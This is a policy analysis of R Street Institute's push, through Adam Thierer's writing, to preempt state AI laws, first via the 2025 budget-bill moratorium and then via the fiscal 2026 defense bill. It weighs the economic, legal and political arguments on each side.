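# R Street's support for preempting state AI laws through the fiscal 2026 defense bill

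## R Street's proposal for a pause on state AI laws, and its 99–1 defeat in July 2025

In November 2025 the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, urged Congress to limit state laws on artificial intelligence through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense policy bill. House Republican leaders were then trying to add such a provision, but they failed in early December.

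The attempt to preempt state AI laws through the defense bill was the second to fail in five months. The first failed on July 1, 2025, when the Senate voted 99–1 to strip a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from President Trump's budget bill. The idea for that ban went back to a May 2024 post on R Street's website.

### R Street and Adam Thierer

Former employees of the Heartland Institute, another free-market think tank, founded R Street in June 2012. *About R Street* gives the institute's mission as support for free markets and "limited, effective government". R Street accepts no government funding. Its site links to its tax filings but does not list its donors. The filings, collected in ProPublica's *R Street Institute* entry, show revenue of $15.1 million in 2024, 99.2 percent of it from contributions.

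Outsiders can trace only part of that money. Private foundations must report their grants. Grantable's *R Street Institute* profile uses those reports to list $28.3 million from 58 grantmakers between 2018 and 2025. The Hewlett Foundation gave the most, $7.1 million, followed by the Knight Foundation with $2.1 million and the United States Energy Foundation with $1.9 million. R Street received about $83 million in contributions from 2018 through 2024, so the traceable grants equal roughly a third of that total.

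Companies don't file such reports, but Google publishes a list of the groups that receive the most substantial contributions from its US public policy team, including R Street (Google's *Trade Associations and Membership Organizations* (2025)). The list doesn't give amounts. It also includes the National Conference of State Legislatures, which opposed the ban on state AI laws, so being listed is poor evidence of a group's position on those laws.

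Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at R Street, is its main writer on AI. He previously spent 12 years at the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, according to his Federalist Society biography. He also sat on an AI commission of the US Chamber of Commerce, which later backed the ban.

### Preemption with and without federal rules

Federal preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause. It can happen because a state law conflicts with a federal one, or because Congress intends federal law alone to govern a whole field. Congress can also explicitly bar states from enforcing certain laws, which lawyers call express preemption.

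Most of the argument about preempting state AI laws is over what Congress puts in their place. Congress can write a national standard and forbid states to depart from it, or it can impose a bare moratorium, which forbids states to act for a set number of years without setting federal rules. In *1,000 AI Bills* (2025), Thierer and Kevin Frazier, an AI law fellow at the University of Texas, presented express preemption and a moratorium as alternatives. A month later, their question-and-answer guide, *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (2025), classed the moratorium as a kind of express preemption. The guide is legally correct, but the difference that matters politically is whether federal rules come with the ban.

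Critics objected most strongly to a moratorium with no federal rules attached. Opponents writing in Just Security summed it up as "we choose not to regulate, and we won't let states either", and thought it was probably unconstitutional. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued from the history of other industries that federal regulation tends to come when people who want rules can strike a deal with companies that fear many state requirements more than a single federal one. For that reason, major preemption laws have usually been bipartisan. A moratorium alone offers nothing to people who want rules.

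### The learning period moratorium

Thierer published his proposal, "Getting AI Policy Right Through a Learning Period Moratorium", on May 29, 2024. Six days later he attached the whole post to his testimony before Congress's Joint Economic Committee (Thierer (2024), in *Submitted Statement of Adam Thierer*). Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, had just signed the first comprehensive state AI law, while warning that a patchwork of differing state laws would deter competition. California was advancing a bill on "frontier" models, the largest and most capable AI systems.

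The moratorium would have blocked any new general-purpose AI regulator, new licensing schemes and open-ended liability for algorithms, and preempted state and local rules that interfered with a national market. It would have applied to the federal government as well as the states. Thierer was at least as worried about the Biden administration's executive order on AI as about Colorado's AI law. He expected the pause to give small firms and open-source developers room to grow, and to give lawmakers time to learn which problems needed rules. Existing civil rights and consumer protection law would still have applied. He wanted exemptions for areas of traditional state authority, including education, insurance and law enforcement. He did not say how many years the pause should last.

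One objection to the word "learning" is that lawmakers have less to learn from if states can't try rules. Lichfield (2025), in *Why Both Sides Are Right—and Wrong—About A Moratorium on State AI Laws*, argued that it is hard to think of a better way to learn than running 50 experiments at once, at least for laws about how people use AI. Thierer's answer, which he gave Congress later that year, was that the experiment breaks down when a state as large as California or New York in effect sets the rule for everyone. That answer is decent for rules on building frontier models, since a developer can't easily build a separate model for each state, but much weaker for a ban on deepfakes in one state's elections.

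Thierer also cited precedents. The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 stopped states from imposing "multiple and discriminatory taxes" on electronic commerce, and a 2004 law delayed federal safety rules for commercial human spaceflight. Neither closely resembles a pause on state AI laws, because the tax law blocked one narrow kind of state measure and the spaceflight law restrained federal regulators, not states. His other example, the Telecommunications Act of 1996, did override state barriers to competition, but it left a federal regulator in charge. In the 2024 post, Thierer complained that this regulator was still overregulating.

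By April 2025 Trump was in office and the worry about federal AI regulation had mostly gone. Thierer (2025) made clear in *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, his comments to a House Energy and Commerce working group, that the pause was his second choice. "Optimally", he wrote, Congress would preempt state barriers comprehensively. He doubted that lawmakers could agree on what a federal framework should contain, so he proposed the moratorium instead. He argued that it should at least stop state laws on frontier models, like the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed. He also wanted Congress to consider covering laws on AI discrimination, like Colorado's.

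Six weeks later the Energy and Commerce Committee approved a moratorium. AP's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025) credits Thierer with first proposing the idea, and so does Lichfield. The dates support them, since Thierer's post came almost a year before the House text, and neither account mentions an earlier proposal. That credit does not extend to the House wording. Lichfield thought the House version much broader than Thierer's, which he read as covering only rules on AI developers. That reading is a little generous, because Thierer's clause about state rules that interfere with a national market could apply much more widely. The House text differed more clearly in binding only the states and having no exemption for education, insurance or law enforcement. It also would have stopped states from enforcing existing AI laws, while Thierer had written mostly about new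 ones.

### What the budget bill would have blocked

The provision was Section 43201(c) of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the budget bill that carried most of Trump's domestic agenda. For ten years from enactment, no state, city or county could enforce a law regulating any of three things, which Frazier and Thierer set out in their guide:

- an AI model, meaning software that uses AI and statistical or machine-learning techniques to turn a defined set of inputs into outputs;
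- an AI system, meaning any data system, hardware, tool or utility that runs wholly or partly on AI;
- an automated decision system, meaning a computational process that produces something like a score or a recommendation and so materially influences or replaces a human decision.

The last category is very wide. It takes in processes built on ordinary statistical modeling, so a conventional credit score would probably count.

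Under the pause's exceptions, states could still enforce laws whose main purpose and effect was to help people deploy AI, or to streamline permits and zoning in ways that aided its adoption. They could charge reasonable, cost-based fees if they charged comparable non-AI systems the same. The most important exception preserved any requirement that federal law imposed, or that applied in the same way to comparable systems outside the three categories. This protected generally applicable laws, such as a consumer protection statute that covers AI without singling it out. Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, writes that the provision barred state laws "entirely", which is too strong given these exceptions. His objection that it offered no federal oversight in place of state laws is better founded.

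To see how the line would have worked, suppose a state suspects that lenders' software is turning down Black applicants more often than white applicants with the same finances.

A state might require every lender that uses AI to have its model audited for bias each year. Because that requirement applies only to lenders that use AI, the moratorium would have blocked it. A law forbidding racial discrimination in lending, however the lender reaches its decisions, would have survived, and the state could have used it to sue a lender whose AI discriminated. Losing the audit would still have mattered, because a rejected applicant usually has no way of knowing how the software treated anyone else.

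Frazier and Thierer recommended a middle course to states, which was to strengthen general anti-discrimination law for all automated decision-making systems used in lending. They presented this as safe, but it is hard to see why. Automated decision systems were one of the three things states could not regulate, and the exception required equal treatment with comparable systems outside those categories. In May, Thierer had taken nearly the opposite view in *Expert Perspectives on 10-Year Moratorium on Enforcement of US State AI Laws*, where he approved of the provision because it would limit "backdoor AI regulation" through new state rules on automated decision-making. Courts would have had to resolve whether such laws were allowed with little help from the bill, which never defined "regulating".

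### Why the budget rules mattered

Republicans put the moratorium in this bill to use budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by simple majority. An ordinary bill often needs 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, and the moratorium was unlikely to get that many.

Under the Senate's Byrd rule, a reconciliation bill may not include provisions that have no effect on the budget, or whose budgetary effect is "merely incidental" to another aim. A ban on state AI laws did not fit easily within that rule. Supporters pointed to the accompanying $500 million for AI modernization and argued that a uniform national market would raise tax revenue. If the Senate's parliamentarian had advised against the provision, keeping it would have taken 60 votes, the threshold that reconciliation is used to avoid.

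Lawmakers later made the pause a funding condition, so that only states that backed off AI regulation could get certain federal subsidies for broadband or AI infrastructure, according to WCCB Charlotte's *Senate strikes AI provision from GOP bill after uproar from the states*. That made the pause look more like a budget measure. It also meant that states no longer faced a flat prohibition and could in principle regulate AI if they gave up the subsidies.

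### The Senate vote

On May 22, 2025, the House passed the bill with the ten-year version of the pause in it. The day before, Thierer had told a House subcommittee that American developers risked being squeezed between the "Brussels Effect" of European regulation and the "Sacramento Effect" of state mandates.

In the Senate, the provision was the top priority for large technology companies including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025), and White House advisers pushed for it. Seventeen Republican governors and a coalition of 40 state attorneys general opposed it, according to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism* (2025). The Heritage Foundation and children's safety groups also opposed it. The consumer group Public Citizen estimated that the moratorium would block at least 200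 existing state laws, from deepfake bans to rules on self-driving cars (Bloomberg Government's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025)).

In the last days before the vote, Republican senators Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee and Ted Cruz of Texas worked out a compromise that cut the pause to five years. Thierer endorsed it on June 30 as "a path forward". By the next morning, Blackburn had dropped the deal and joined Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington state, in moving to strike the whole provision. The Senate agreed 99–1 during an all-night session of amendment votes.

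The 99–1 vote somewhat overstates the opposition. Senate leaders had initially backed the provision, and since only one senator voted against striking it, nearly all its supporters must have voted to remove it after the compromise collapsed. Still, the provision had little firm support, since its own backers abandoned it overnight.

Thierer blamed the defeat on his own political camp, telling AP that "the animus surrounding Big Tech" among Republicans had been "the differentiating factor". There is good evidence for this, as the conservative activist Mike Davis had gone on Steve Bannon's show to attack the provision as "AI amnesty" for "trillion-dollar Big Tech monopolists". But his explanation leaves out Blackburn's own complaint that Congress had passed no laws on problems such as children's safety online, while the states had. She wanted federal protections in place before Congress blocked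 state ones, and someone could object to a bare moratorium on those grounds without being hostile to Big Tech.

### The request renewed

Thierer testified in Congress again on September 18, 2025, before a House Judiciary subcommittee. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"* (2025), he said lawmakers could try the moratorium again or preempt specific kinds of state law, and this time he described what specific preemption might look like.

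States would lose the power to regulate frontier models and the laboratories that build them. Oversight would go to the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and Congress could give them more money and authority. States could no longer require audits or impact assessments for algorithmic bias before a product reached the market, but they could still punish harmful uses under general law. A standing federal working group would try to settle common definitions for whatever remained. States would keep the power to regulate AI in policing, schools and elections.

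He also gave federal rules a slightly larger role. In May, he and Frazier had written that Congress could "eventually" add light requirements, and called the details secondary to removing state power. In September, he said Congress could consider such rules "simultaneously" and suggested transparency requirements or tailored liability rules. This partly addressed Blackburn's complaint, but his plan still required limits on states while leaving federal rules optional.

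## What R Street argued in November 2025, and how the arguments hold up

On November 18, 2025, President Trump called on social media for "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes". Within a week, the R Street Institute published *Congress has fresh chance to address AI governance and federal-state division of powers*, an essay in which Thierer urged Congress to preempt state AI laws through the defense bill.

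House leaders had not released any text, so Thierer was backing an approach rather than a bill. He wrote that the NDAA could include a "revised multi-year regulatory pause" on state and local laws that single out AI, along with federal answers to some of the problems states were trying to address. These included the safety and transparency of AI models and the risks chatbots pose to children. He did not say how long the pause should last or which state laws it should cover, although his September testimony had gone through state laws by category.

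Thierer advised Congress not to settle everything in one bill, since that might overload a compromise and produce no law. He said Congress should start with a "baseline proposal" on federal and state powers and build on it "in coming months and years". He preferred a law, but said the White House could also act alone, by using the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission against state overreach or by restricting grants to states that over-regulated.

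### Interstate commerce

Thierer started from the Constitution. The framers gave Congress power over interstate commerce because the federal government could do little under the Articles of Confederation to stop states from putting up trade barriers against each other. Congress later used that power to override conflicting state laws on railroads, pharmaceuticals, aviation and the internet, and Thierer wanted it to do the same for AI.

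This is a good argument that Congress may preempt some state AI laws, but it doesn't settle how many. Bullock (2025), writing for the Institute for Law & AI in *AI Federalism*, agrees that building frontier models is largely a matter of interstate commerce and that the federal government would ideally be its main regulator. But he argues that Congress has never preempted state law on a new technology as broadly as the budget-bill moratorium would have, unless it also regulated the technology heavily itself.

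The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 stopped states from regulating airlines' rates, routes and services. States kept their laws on damaged luggage, airport zoning and pilot licensing. Congress went much further with medical devices, barring states from adding requirements that differ from the federal ones, but it had also set up an intricate system of federal regulation for those devices.

Federal and state roles in regulating electricity took longer to settle. Cities and then states regulated it for about fifty years before Congress put interstate wholesale sales under federal regulation in 1935, and states still license electricians. Bullock doubts that anyone could have defined those roles a few years after the technology appeared. He concludes that Congress should preempt narrow kinds of state law, one at a time, once it has some idea of what it is preempting.

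The history is strong evidence against a broad ten-year pause but much weaker evidence against a short, narrow one. Bullock himself thinks a two-year pause might be acceptable for well-defined categories of law, and he grants that early regulation can lock an industry into bad rules. Thierer does not specify in his essay which kind of pause he wanted.

In *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, a report for the progressive Center for American Progress, Alvarez (2025) raises a different constitutional problem. The Tenth Amendment reserves to the states the powers the Constitution does not give the federal government, and the moratorium made no exception for how states run their own institutions. One Texas court, for example, requires lawyers to certify that AI tools did not fabricate their evidence or citations. It is hard to see why Congress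 would need to block that rule to regulate interstate commerce.

Alvarez's objection is much weaker for state rules on AI products sold nationwide. Thierer had also partly answered it in September by proposing to leave AI in elections, policing and schools to the states. In November he said only that Congress might cede "some AI issues".

### Bills and laws

Thierer's first evidence of a patchwork was the more than 1,100 AI-related proposals that policymakers had floated in 2025. The number is accurate, but most of the proposals failed, and most of those that passed put no requirements on businesses that build or use AI.

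In *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025), MultiState, a firm that tracks legislation for clients, counted 1,136 AI-related bills introduced by state legislators and 136 enacted as of November 21. Of the enacted laws, 65 dealt with deepfakes, mostly by penalizing the people who make or spread them. Another 19 covered only government use of AI, and 26 imposed no requirements, such as laws setting up study groups. The remaining 26, about 2 percent of the bills introduced, set requirements for private developers or deployers (businesses that use AI in their work). Only five of those applied broadly, rather than to a particular profession or use. MultiState's year-end update, *2025 State of State AI Policy*, raised the totals to 1,208 bills, 144 laws and 28 laws with private-sector requirements.

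Other trackers define AI laws differently and get different totals. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics' *State Technology Policy Report 2025* counts 159 AI laws, and the Consumer Federation of America (2025) had already counted 219 by September. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) covers a narrower group of 210 bills that could affect private companies, about 20 of which passed. By any of these counts, states passed far fewer than a thousand new regulations.

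Many of the bills would not have regulated AI companies even if passed. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, estimated in *Mythbusting the supposed 1,000+ AI state bills* that about 40 percent of an earlier batch weren't really about AI, and that about 90 percent of the rest set no specific requirements for developers. *The AI Patchwork Emerges* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank, likewise calls the vast majority of the 2025 laws harmless.

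Thierer's "Sacramento Effect" is a better argument than the bill count, at least for frontier models. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a framework for managing their models' risks, and one such law can matter more than a hundred laws on deepfakes. But if a few frontier laws are the problem, Congress could preempt those without pausing the rest.

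### The Colorado estimate

In the essay, Thierer's most specific estimate of the harm from state regulation was that Colorado's 2024 AI law could leave the state with 40,000 fewer jobs and $7 billion less in economic output by 2030. He took the figures from *Unintended Costs* (Young, McKennie and Hereford, 2025), a study by the Common Sense Institute. The institute is a Colorado research group that was founded by business and community leaders and calls itself "a leading voice for free enterprise".

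The Colorado law covers AI used in important decisions about people, such as whether they get a job, a loan or an apartment. Businesses must manage the risk of discrimination, assess their systems every year, tell people when AI is involved, and let them appeal. The law had not taken effect when the study came out in August 2025, so there were no compliance costs to measure. The study instead used assumed costs in REMI, a commercial model of regional economies.

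The estimate Thierer cited assumes that the law would raise production costs by 1 percent in finance, housing, healthcare, education, insurance and legal services. The study gives three reasons for choosing 1 percent: the figure was conservative, there was little data, and it would show that even a small cost could do significant damage. None of these is evidence that the law would raise costs by 1 percent. The study's other estimates show how much the results depend on the starting assumption.

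| What Young and colleagues assumed | Jobs lost in 2030 | GDP lost in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Venture capital investment grows 17% less | 328 | $61 million |
| Venture capital investment grows 39.6% less | 764 | $143 million |
| Spending on human resources technology rises 10% | 1,480 | $171 million |
| The technology sector adds about 40% less to GDP growth | 30,359 | $5.5 billion |
| Production costs rise 1% in six industries | About 40,000 | Over $4 billion |

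One percent is a large sum here because it applies to everything the six industries spend, including a hospital's nurses and a university's buildings. The human resources estimate allows a rough check. Young and colleagues assumed that employers across the state would spend an extra $99.4 million a year, and the model projected 1,480 lost jobs as a result. If job losses rise in proportion to costs, compliance would have to cost about $2.7 billion a year to eliminate 40,000 jobs. The proportion will vary by industry, but the study contains no evidence of costs anywhere near that size.

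The $7 billion figure measures economic output, which is close to total business sales and counts intermediate goods as well as final ones. The study's figure for lost GDP is smaller, at a little over $4 billion.

The developer estimate of about 30,000 jobs has a different weakness. It is based on research on venture capital in Europe, which found that the average deal raised 39.6 percent less money after the General Data Protection Regulation, a privacy law. The estimate applies a cut of about 40 percent to the whole technology sector's contribution to Colorado's growth. But the fall in deal size doesn't measure a change in the sector's output, and this step multiplied the estimated job losses by 40. The Colorado Chamber of Commerce (2026) was still citing the 30,000 figure in June 2026.

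Even if the estimates were sound, they would be weak evidence for preemption. The model counts business that moves to other states as a loss to Colorado, although the country as a whole may lose much less. It also measures the cost of strict rules rather than the cost of rules that differ between states. A federal law with Colorado's requirements would impose the same compliance costs in Colorado and extend them to the other 49 states. The study mostly leaves out effects on consumers, so it gives almost no indication of what people would gain if the law prevented discrimination.

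Governor Polis's doubts when he signed the law are better evidence that it was a problem. R Street Institute's *Blue State AI Regulations Could Threaten U.S. Competitiveness* notes that he later endorsed a federal moratorium. Legislators could not agree on a rewrite in a 2025 special session, so they only postponed the law to June 2026. No other state enacted a similar law in 2025, according to MultiState, though Virginia's legislature passed one that the governor vetoed.

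But Polis also asked for a "cohesive federal approach" at the signing. Thierer also quoted a former chairman of President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, who favored federal preemption "with its own framework". Polis and the former chairman both called for federal rules, which Thierer's proposal left optional.

### Investment and small firms

Thierer pointed to the roughly $400 billion that companies were expected to spend on AI infrastructure in 2025, and warned that a patchwork of state laws could slow or reverse such investment. But that spending grew while states were passing AI laws at a record rate, so it is not evidence that those laws had deterred investors. Thierer could fairly reply that the most demanding laws had not yet taken effect, but that makes his warning a forecast, and the Colorado study was his main attempt to quantify it.

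His argument about small firms is more convincing. States define terms such as "high-risk", "developer" and "deployer" differently, and working out which definitions apply costs a startup nearly as much as it costs Google. Reason's *Leaving AI Regulation to the States Could Strangle AI* (2025) similarly argues that large companies with big legal departments can handle differing state laws that would shut out startups. Engine, which lobbies for startups, also asks for clear and uniform rules in *How 2025 state legislative sessions grew the AI patchwork*.

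Alvarez concedes that small firms' worries "may not be baseless" but argues that large companies would gain at least as much from preemption, and notes that they lobbied for it. She adds that the same companies often opposed federal privacy bills that would have given them a single national standard. This is a reason to be suspicious of the companies, but it doesn't show that preemption would fail to help startups.

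A better reply is that states can exempt small firms, and some do. Colorado's law excuses businesses with fewer than 50 employees from its risk assessments, according to S&P Global's *Little tech braces for impact of state AI law patchwork* (2025). SB 53's main duties apply to large frontier developers. Exempt firms avoid most of the cost of complying, though they still bear the cost of finding out whether they are exempt in each state.

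### Health innovations

Thierer argued that state rules would also delay medical advances, including personalized medicine. He cited a survey by the consultancy Manatt Health, which found that 47 states had introduced more than 250 health-related AI bills by October 2025 and that 21 states had enacted 33 of them.

Most of the health laws in MultiState's list have little to do with developing new treatments. Maryland, Nebraska and Texas limited how insurers' reviewers can use AI to deny care. Another Texas law requires health practitioners to check information from AI before adding it to a patient's record. Oregon barred software from using nurses' titles. More generally, the Future of Privacy Forum found that the 2025 laws had moved away from requiring impact assessments and toward requiring that people be told when they are dealing with AI.

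Thierer has a better example in Illinois, which prohibited AI from conducting therapy with clients or making treatment decisions independently of a licensed professional. That law keeps a whole kind of product off the market in one state, which would hurt patients there if AI therapy works well and protect them if it is dangerous.

Thierer also complained that innovators already face many barriers to getting drugs and medical devices approved. Those barriers are mostly federal, so preempting state AI laws would leave them in place. Federal law also already stops states from adding different requirements for medical devices.

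### Competition with China

Thierer argued that AI policy belonged in the NDAA because of competition with China. He described an "AI Cold War" in which China promotes its systems abroad through its Digital Silk Road program. If those systems spread faster than American ones, he argued, China's values of censorship and control would spread with them. He said a national framework that encouraged innovation would help the United States win.

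The weakest part of the argument is the connection between state laws and the race with China. Thierer gave no estimate of how much state laws would slow American developers relative to Chinese ones, and most of these laws probably wouldn't slow them at all. Minnesota's ban on election deepfakes, for example, does nothing for China. State rules on frontier models could matter more, but national security also gives the government the most reason to want oversight of those models. Bullock lists measures that would serve both aims, such as testing frontier models for security risks and requiring developers to report serious incidents. Thierer's September proposal to put frontier oversight in a federal AI center was similar.

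In *You Don’t Beat China by Letting Big Tech Run Wild*, a commentary from the conservative Heritage Foundation, Dorsey (2025) accepted the goal of beating China but argued that preemption without federal standards would work against it. She wrote that America has to persuade its people to use AI, whereas China can order its people to. She cited surveys in which 83 percent of people in China, but only 39 percent in the United States, saw AI products as more beneficial than harmful. In another survey, 81 percent of respondents said they would be more willing to trust AI if laws governed its use.

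These numbers show that Americans are wary of AI and say they want it regulated. They don't show that regulation would make people use it more, because what people tell pollsters about trust poorly predicts what they do. *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden 2026), a study for the conservative Institute for Family Studies, cites a report that ChatGPT's weekly users grew from 500 million to over 900 million in a year. That growth is hard to reconcile with Dorsey's claim that people who distrust AI "simply don't use it." Her argument may hold better for hospitals, banks and other businesses with wary customers, but she offers no direct evidence for it. On China, then, neither side had shown that its policy would help.

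### What general laws would still cover

Thierer rejected the charge that a pause would leave people unprotected. He again argued that generally applicable laws would remain in force, including product recall powers and the right to sue for harm under the common law. He quoted Biden administration officials who said there was "no AI exemption for the laws on the books". States could still decide where companies may build data centers.

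Much of this is right. A company that uses a chatbot to defraud customers has committed fraud, and Utah's AI law mainly confirms this. Hayden, who thinks the problem of a patchwork of state laws is exaggerated, also finds that many AI consumer protection laws restate that illegal conduct is still illegal when someone uses AI. If so, people would lose little from a pause on such laws.

Some laws that single out AI do more than restate the old rules, though. One that California passed in 2025 stops defendants who built or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. It is meant to make ordinary liability law work when AI is involved, but because it names AI, a pause like the one in the budget bill could well have blocked it. Another California law requires operators of companion chatbots, which are designed to act as friends or partners, to have a protocol for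 users who express suicidal thoughts. Without that law, a family could still sue after a death, but general law might not require the company to prepare for the danger.

Alvarez gives the example of Utah, which recently extended its criminal definition of child sexual abuse material to cover AI-generated images. The House version of the moratorium protected state criminal laws, but a Senate version dropped that exemption and might have blocked Utah's change. She also points out that private companies could have gone to court over which laws the moratorium blocked. A state might then have spent years defending a law that Congress never meant to block.

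Bullock asks what would have happened if states had been limited to generally applicable laws for electricity. Rules on licensing electricians and burying power lines single out electricity, so Washington would have had to handle both. The comparison is a little unfair to Thierer, who had wanted exemptions for areas of traditional state authority. But it shows why states shouldn't be limited to general laws, since many sensible safety rules have to name the technology that creates the danger.

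### Whether federal rules should come first

Thierer advised Congress to start with a baseline and add to it later, which raises the question of why Congress would return to it. Bullock argues that preempting the states first weakens the incentive for the kind of bargain the Carnegie Endowment described, making federal rules less likely. Unlike Thierer, Dorsey wanted Congress to pass federal standards first and then preempt conflicting state laws.

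Bullock admits that waiting may let some bad state laws take effect. He thinks those laws would strengthen the case for preemption, as Colorado's had already done before anyone enforced it. But that does little to help companies that have to comply in the meantime.

Thierer answered that a bill with too much in it might not pass. That is a serious worry, because members of Congress introduced more than 150 AI bills in the session that ended in January 2025 and passed none, according to Young and colleagues. But for the same reason, if Congress passed the pause first, the rules that were supposed to follow might never arrive.

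Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, had proposed a narrower exchange. Congress would set transparency requirements for frontier developers that were slightly stronger than those in existing state laws. In return, it would preempt state laws on algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure and mental health for three years. Bullock thought the mental health category was too broad but the overall balance was about right. Thierer proposed no comparable exchange in his essay, although his September testimony contained elements of one.

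Thierer cited the Take It Down Act, the 2025 federal law against digital revenge porn, as evidence that Congress could agree on AI rules. Congress passed it without first blocking state deepfake laws, and 38 states enacted such laws between 2023 and 2025.

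## The attempt to amend the defense bill, the opposition and the outcome

House Republican leaders had begun their campaign shortly before R Street published its essay. On November 17, 2025, Steve Scalise of Louisiana, the House majority leader, told Punchbowl News that they were still considering using the NDAA to preempt state AI laws, in an interview reproduced in Tech Oversight Project's *ALERT* (2025). Punchbowl's reporters called the effort "a really big lift". Scalise would need to win over some of the members who had defeated the budget-bill moratorium, and Congress hoped to settle the defense bill before Thanksgiving, ten days later.

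Trump endorsed the idea the next evening, writing "Put it in the NDAA, or pass a separate Bill" in a post quoted by Quinlan (2025) in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. During the July fight, he had made no direct public statement, and only Senator Cruz had mentioned Trump's support, according to Duball in *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam*.

On November 19 reporters obtained a draft executive order that showed what Trump might do without Congress. It would have created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and cut off some broadband money to states with laws the administration considered "onerous". The White House then held the order back, which left Congress under pressure to produce its own measure (Axios' *Republicans ready new proposal to block state AI laws* (2025)).

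Scalise and David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, led the drive in private while technology lobbyists pressed lawmakers to support it. They mainly wanted to stop regulation in New York and California, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025). Meta, OpenAI, Google and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had argued for a federal standard that would override state rules, according to *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025), a Bloomberg story republished by Insurance Journal.

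The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimated that a ten-year pause would save the federal government $600 billion (S&P Global, 2025). The group expected the savings to come from cheaper procurement and from taxes on an AI productivity boom. The estimate therefore depends on the premise that state laws would otherwise hold back much of that boom, which the two sides disputed.

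### How a new provision could enter the bill

Neither chamber had put preemption in its version of the defense bill. The House had passed its version on September 10 and the Senate on October 9, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA* (2026). Both chambers have to pass the same text before a bill can become law, and negotiators write that text after the first round of votes. Scalise wanted to add preemption during these negotiations.

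The leaders of the House and Senate Armed Services Committees agreed on a new text of the defense bill without a formal conference committee, in which negotiators are supposed to settle only the points where the House and Senate versions differ. They attached the text to an unrelated bill as a House amendment. This procedure allowed them to include provisions that neither chamber had passed. Members who disliked one provision would have had to vote against the entire defense bill to stop it.

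Mike Rogers, the Alabama Republican who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, described the negotiators' custom of adding outside material "when the four corners of the committees of jurisdiction agree to it" (Washington Examiner's *AI regulation ban eludes White House despite defense bill push*). The four corners are the top Republican and top Democrat on the relevant committee in each chamber. Rogers understood that they had not agreed on AI, so he opposed adding the provision.

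For AI, the relevant committees were most likely House Energy and Commerce and Senate Commerce. Frank Pallone, the top Democrat on the House committee, said on November 19 that Congress must let states protect their residents. His Senate counterpart, Maria Cantwell, had joined Blackburn in July in moving to strike the moratorium. The custom therefore gave an effective veto to two Democrats who were unlikely to agree to a bare moratorium.

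### The unpublished text

Scalise released neither the provision's text nor an outline of its scope and length, as MacKenzie noted in *Last-Minute AI Law Preemption May Sneak into the NDAA*, written for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that opposed the attempt. Reporters learned of several competing drafts. On November 20, according to Axios, the drafts ranged from language modeled on California's new frontier AI law to a limited form of preemption. Some would have replaced state rules with a narrow set of federal standards.

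Leaders were also considering whether to combine preemption with rules on children's online safety, according to a Politico report cited in Tech Brew's *Trump and congressional GOP revive push to block state AI laws* (2025). These reports suggest that at least some drafts were narrower than the budget-bill moratorium, although nobody outside the talks could check this.

Some news stories, including 960 The Patriot's *Debate over AI heats up as GOP scraps moratorium*, described the proposal as a ten-year ban. They probably took the figure from the first House version of the budget bill, since no published text for the NDAA specified a number of years. Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise* (2025) instead reported that it was unclear what the text would have been.

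### State officials

Thirty-six attorneys general wrote to Congress on November 25 to oppose a ban on state AI laws. They represented 32 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, according to their national association (NAAG, 2025). One was the attorney general of Louisiana, the home state of Scalise and House Speaker Mike Johnson. The group was slightly smaller than the 40 who had opposed the budget-bill moratorium.

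The attorneys general, arguing mainly as enforcers, wrote that scams, deepfakes and harmful chatbot conversations were reaching children and older people, and that states needed to be able to respond as the threats changed. They wanted Congress to write rules with the states.

State lawmakers had sent their own letter a day earlier, arguing that states might be "better positioned than Congress or federal agencies to respond in real time". MacKenzie, in *290 State Lawmakers Urge Opposition to AI Law Preemption in the NDAA*, reports more than 290 signers from 43 states. His party breakdown of 176 Democrats, 103 Republicans and one independent adds up to only 280, perhaps because he counted the parties before the last signatures arrived. On either count, more than a third were Republicans.

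That point about speed is fair, but it is a weaker answer to Thierer's complaint about the Sacramento Effect, because a state that quickly regulates a nationwide product can also quickly set the rule for other states.

### Advocacy groups, unions and whistleblowers

More than 250 organizations, including parents' groups, artists, environmentalists and teachers' unions, signed a letter to Congress on November 19 (Demand Progress, *250+ Orgs to Congress*, 2025). The AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, wrote separately the next day on behalf of 64 unions with nearly 15 million workers. It objected that Congress would be taking away states' ability to protect workers (AFL-CIO, 2025).

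The organizations claimed that preemption would leave a company unaccountable even if it deliberately designed an algorithm to cause foreseeable harm (Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws within the NDAA* (2025)). They could not have known this without legislative text, and the claim would not have been true of the budget-bill version, which preserved generally applicable laws.

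Their better argument was that state regulators often can't enforce a general law against discrimination without finding out how an AI system works. If Congress blocked the state laws that require companies to disclose this, they wrote, regulators would have trouble enforcing the general law. Thierer had relied heavily on general laws to protect people during a pause, but he did not address this problem in his essay.

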